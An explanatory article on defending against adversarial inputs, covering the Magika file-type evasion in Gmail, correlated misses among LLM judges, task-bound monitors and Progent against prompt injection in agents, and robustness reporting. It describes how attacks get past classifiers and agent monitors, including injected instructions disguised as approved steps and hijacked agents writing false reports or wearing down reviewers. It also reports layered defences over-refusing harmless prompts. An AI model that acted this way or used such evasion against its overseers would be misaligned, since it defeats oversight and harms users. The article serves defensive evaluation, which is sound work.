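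A file-type classifier doesn't judge whether a file is malicious, but the recall of the whole system depends on it. Suppose it identifies a share a of malicious files correctly, the right scanner catches a share r_right of the files it receives, and the wrong scanner catches r_wrong. Then

system recall = a × r_right + (1 − a) × r_wrong.

If r_right is 95%, r_wrong is 10% and the classifier is right 99% of the time, the system catches 94% of malicious files. If an attacker makes the classifier wrong 90% of the time, the system catches 18.5%, even though the scanners are as good as before.

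In October 2025, researchers from Google and Google DeepMind reported how easily an attacker could do this. The researchers had full access to the model because Gmail was using the parameters Google had published. They made only changes that kept each file in a valid format, and tested seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file in 90% of cases, and more changes raised this to 100%. These results are based on about 70 files, ten of each type.

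The 90% is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share of malware that reached an inbox. The evidence that malware could get through Gmail is a single demonstration with one malicious PDF, and it needed several favourable conditions:

- The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, so that the first stage would pass it.
- They removed the ".pdf" extension. Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to its PDF scanner, whatever Magika's verdict.
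- They also altered the file so that older, rule-based tools would not recognise its type.
- The recipient's computer had to open a file with no extension. Ubuntu 22 did so, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename the file.

Gmail delivered the PDF to a second account that the researchers controlled. They report no result for the same file without the bytes that misled Magika, so we can't tell from their report how much of the bypass depended on those bytes. They checked that the malicious functions still worked in the demonstration files, but did not check this across all seven formats.

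To defend the model, the researchers tried retraining it from a different random start. This helped a little, but ten-byte changes that fooled one version still fooled another 35% of the time. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when it covered ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when it covered 15-byte changes. Google finally deployed a private model that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before classifying them. Against this defence, an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

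Comparing 13 bytes and 90% with 50 bytes and 20% overstates the improvement, because the first attacker had the production model's parameters and the second had neither the parameters nor the key. An attacker who searches directly against the deployed model does better than one who relies on substitutes. The limit of 50 bytes is also artificial, since the researchers found that most common formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file. They aimed to make the file-type model hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, and did not claim to have solved the problem.

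### When a second layer helps

The extension rule was a second layer of defence in Gmail, and the researchers had to get around it as well as Magika. If a system blocks an input whenever any layer flags it, a malicious input gets through only when every layer misses it. For two layers with miss rates m_1 and m_2, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

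m_1 m_2 + ρ × √(m_1(1 − m_1) × m_2(1 − m_2)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. The miss rates simply multiply if ρ is zero. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks then miss 1% together, but they miss 5.5% if ρ is 0.5 and 10% if ρ is 1.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this for systems that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that the systems should block. Some of the systems' layers were language models asked to judge each action, and another was a list of 174 text-matching rules.

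| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Predicted if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge was much less useful than expected from its miss rate, because the judges tended to miss the same actions. The rules made different mistakes from the judges. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap between judges came from some actions being harder to recognise; estimates ranged from 32% to 62%.

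A layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to the whole system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting requests for human review as misses), but the new rules caught nothing that a set of three judges had missed. Making different mistakes from the other layers isn't enough either, since the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection from areas they didn't cover.

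Buying products from different vendors does not guarantee that their detections are independent. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) summarises several studies that found groups of antivirus products with highly correlated detections. One of those studies suggested that vendors were copying or sharing information.

Yang's actions came from a fixed collection, but an attacker can search for one input that every layer passes. The correlation measured on ordinary attacks is weak evidence of how hard that search is. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked pairs of jailbreak defences directly, none of the four pairs stopped more attacks than its stronger member had stopped alone. Another layer makes the search harder if the changes that help an input past one layer make the other more likely to catch it. For example, misspelling a telltale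 word may get a scam past a word filter but make a filter that looks for odd spelling more likely to flag it.

False alarms also accumulate across layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a seven-layer system refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% suggested by the layers' separate results. The rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower, because the prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones. The gap is still a good reason to measure false alarms on the assembled system.

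### Blocking, human review and limits on actions

When a classifier flags an input, the system can block it or ask a person. The system can also restrict what all inputs can do, flagged or not.

| Response | Main cost | If the classifier misses an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block flagged inputs | False alarms stop legitimate work | The attack gets through |
| Send flagged inputs to a reviewer | Delay and the reviewer's time | The attack gets through without review |
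| Limit what any input can do | Some legitimate tasks fail | The attack can do only what the limits allow |

Reviewing flagged inputs reduces the harm from false alarms, but the classifier in the earlier example flags 1,980 of 100,000 inputs, which would take 66 hours to review at two minutes each. Reviewers also never see the attacks the classifier misses. A rule that requires approval for every payment to a new account avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the classifier's output.

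A classifier that often flags actions for review can look better than it is. One of Yang's judges flagged 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those flags counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. The lower figure is right only if someone reviews each flagged action before it runs and blocks it.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared detectors with limits on an agent's actions. The study used 13 agent tasks and two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, and tested each combination of model and defence against 156 attacks. The strictest limit was a *task-bound monitor*, ordinary program code that allows only the tool calls needed for the user's request.

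| Defence | Attacks succeeded, small model | Attacks succeeded, larger model | Harmless tasks completed, small model | Harmless tasks completed, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Untrusted text marked, plus a detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |

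With the larger model, the detector stopped more attacks than the monitor, but the attacks were fixed and nobody had designed them to evade the detector. The monitor's failures all came from one task, in which the attacker wanted the agent to put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. With the larger model, the monitor missed 8% of attacks, which were all 12 attacks on that task. Stricter checks on tool calls would not help, because the monitor can't check whether a report is true. But a team can predict this weakness from the monitor's rules, whereas it is hard to predict which wordings will get past a detector.

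The monitor also raised the small model's task completion from 50% to 71%. Without it, the model often took unauthorised actions by mistake, even when no one was attacking.

Aljumaily and colleagues studied human review only in a simulation, so the results depend on their assumptions about reviewers. Their reviewer caught 90% of harmful requests at first and became less careful as requests added up. With no monitor, an agent under the attacker's full control got a severe action approved in every run. Even a reviewer who never tired let one through in 93% of runs, because the agent could keep asking. Automatically refusing everything after the first request for approval cut the figure to 17%. Review was more useful behind the task-bound monitor, where it could catch some of the false reports and misleading emails that the monitor allowed.

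### Rules enforced outside the model

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, from June 2026, tested whether limits of this kind hold when the attacker knows about them. The defence was Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about which tools and arguments an agent may use. Ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them during a task. The adaptive attack targeted that model by presenting the malicious action as a routine step the user had already approved.

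The agent ran on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The figures are averages over three runs on AgentDojo tasks. The last two columns give the share of the user's tasks the agent completed under the standard attack.

| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
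| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests it was weak. The paper attributes this to disguising the instruction as routine, which also made the agent less likely to follow it. The result is therefore little evidence of how well Progent would work against a stronger attacker.

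In banking, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. In the workspace application, no attack had succeeded even without a defence, so Progent had no successful attacks to prevent, and it halved the number of completed tasks. It also required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

The test used one fairly weak agent model, one adaptive attack and eight user tasks per application. It has not been through peer review, and LaunchSafe, the company that ran it, builds security tools on the same approach. The paper also lists problems that would remain even if the rules worked perfectly:

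- **Mislabelled text.** These defences usually trust whatever the user types. If an attacker tricks the user into pasting a hostile instruction, the system treats it as the user's own.
- **Tasks that depend on untrusted text.** A user may ask the agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. The email then has to influence the agent's actions. Asking the user to approve each one leads to careless approvals.
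- **Harmful text.** A poisoned document can lead the agent to write a misleading summary without taking any forbidden action.
- **Side channels.** An attacker may learn private information indirectly, for instance from whether a step in the task fails.

The test also did not include attacks that use only tools the user has authorised. The false reports in Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment show that such attacks can work.

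### Choosing between two detectors

Limits on actions make a missed attack less damaging, but the team still has to choose a detector. Suppose detectors A and B both flag 1% of benign inputs. A catches 99% of ordinary attacks and 10% of attacks by people who adapt to it. B catches 95% and 70%. If a share s of malicious inputs comes from adapting attackers, overall recall is

A: 0.99(1 − s) + 0.10s = 0.99 − 0.89s

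B: 0.95(1 − s) + 0.70s = 0.95 − 0.25s.

The two are equal when 0.04 = 0.64s, so A catches more only if s is below 6.25%.

| Share from adapting attackers | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 2% | 97.2% | 94.5% |
| 6.25% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 70.0% |

This comparison treats all misses as equally costly. An attacker who takes the trouble to adapt may be after something more valuable, and can often reuse an input that works. Let k be the cost of missing an adapting attacker divided by the cost of missing an ordinary one. A misses 4 percentage points fewer of the ordinary attacks and 60 points more of the adapted ones, so it has the lower expected cost when

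0.04(1 − s) > 0.60 × s × k, or s < 1 / (1 + 15k).

With k = 1, the limit is again 6.25%. If missing an adapting attacker does ten times as much harm, the limit falls to about 0.7%. If it does a tenth as much, perhaps because the adapted messages are less convincing scams, the limit rises to 40%.

The team probably doesn't know s, and a trial before launch won't reveal it, because attackers can't adapt to a detector they haven't encountered. For the same reason, A will tend to look better in its first weeks. The share of adapting attackers may then rise, since people whose attacks fail have a reason to change them, and anyone who finds a method that works can sell or publish it. The share may rise more for A than for B, because 90% of adapted attacks get past A and only 30% get past B. If adapting attackers made 20% of the attacks on A but only 5% of those on B, A would catch 81% of attacks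 and B 94%.

The share of malicious inputs that come from adapting attackers can rise even if no one else learns to adapt. Suppose 50 of 1,000 malicious inputs, or 5%, come from adapting attackers. On average, A misses about 55 of the 1,000 and B about 63. If the senders of 600 of the other 950 inputs give up, the share rises to 12.5%. A then misses about 49 of the remaining 400, and B about 33.

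A team that expects determined attackers should therefore choose B unless it has good evidence that s will stay very low. A may be better when attackers rarely change their methods, or when other limits make an adapted attack nearly harmless. The team could also run both, as Microsoft does with its ordinary and monotone malware models, but it would have to raise their thresholds to keep the combined false positive rate at 1%.

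### What a robustness report should contain

A buyer can compare A and B only if their developers tested them under the same conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which AI system is safer rest on attack success rates that can't be meaningfully compared. A report should therefore give the test conditions along with the result. The entries below are for an imaginary scam filter, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

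| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Scam filter 3.2, including the software that decodes and normalises messages |
| Threshold | 0.62, chosen on separate data before the test |
| "Review" verdicts | Counted as flagged, because the message waits until a person decides |
| Benign false positive rate | 92 of 10,000 recent legitimate messages: 0.92% (0.75% to 1.13%) |
| Ordinary recall | 380 of 400 scam messages, each from a different campaign: 95.0% (92.4% to 96.7%) |
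| Equivalence set | Rewording, misspelling, look-alike characters and Spanish translation, provided the message still asks for money and explains how to pay; no images |
| Validity check | Two people read all 126 apparent evasions and rejected 12; further searching found no valid evasion for those 12 |
| Attacker's knowledge | Whether each message passed, but not its score or the model's parameters |
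| Attack budget | 200 queries per search |
| Number of attempts | Three separate searches per message, with one success enough to count as an evasion |
| Check on the attack | The same searches defeated the previous version on 81% of the messages it had flagged |
| Worst-case recall | At most 266 of 400: 66.5% (61.7% to 70.9%) |
| Test date | 14 to 18 September 2026 |

The attack succeeded on 114 of the 380 messages that the filter had originally flagged (30%). The filter flagged every tested version of the other 266. The confidence intervals use Wilson's method, as Aljumaily and colleagues do, because it works well for proportions near 0% or 100%. Each message comes from a different campaign so that the results are independent.

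A search gives only an upper limit on worst-case recall, so a buyer shouldn't treat 61.7%, the lower end of the interval, as a guaranteed minimum. The test supports only the upper end, meaning that worst-case recall over this equivalence set is unlikely to exceed about 71%.

Scams sent as images fall outside the example's equivalence set and need a separate test. For a component such as Magika, which only chooses the next scanner, the developer should also report the share of malicious files that the whole system stops. The developer should repeat the test after changing the model, the threshold or the normalising software, and at regular intervals even if nothing has changed, because attackers will have had more time to study the filter.
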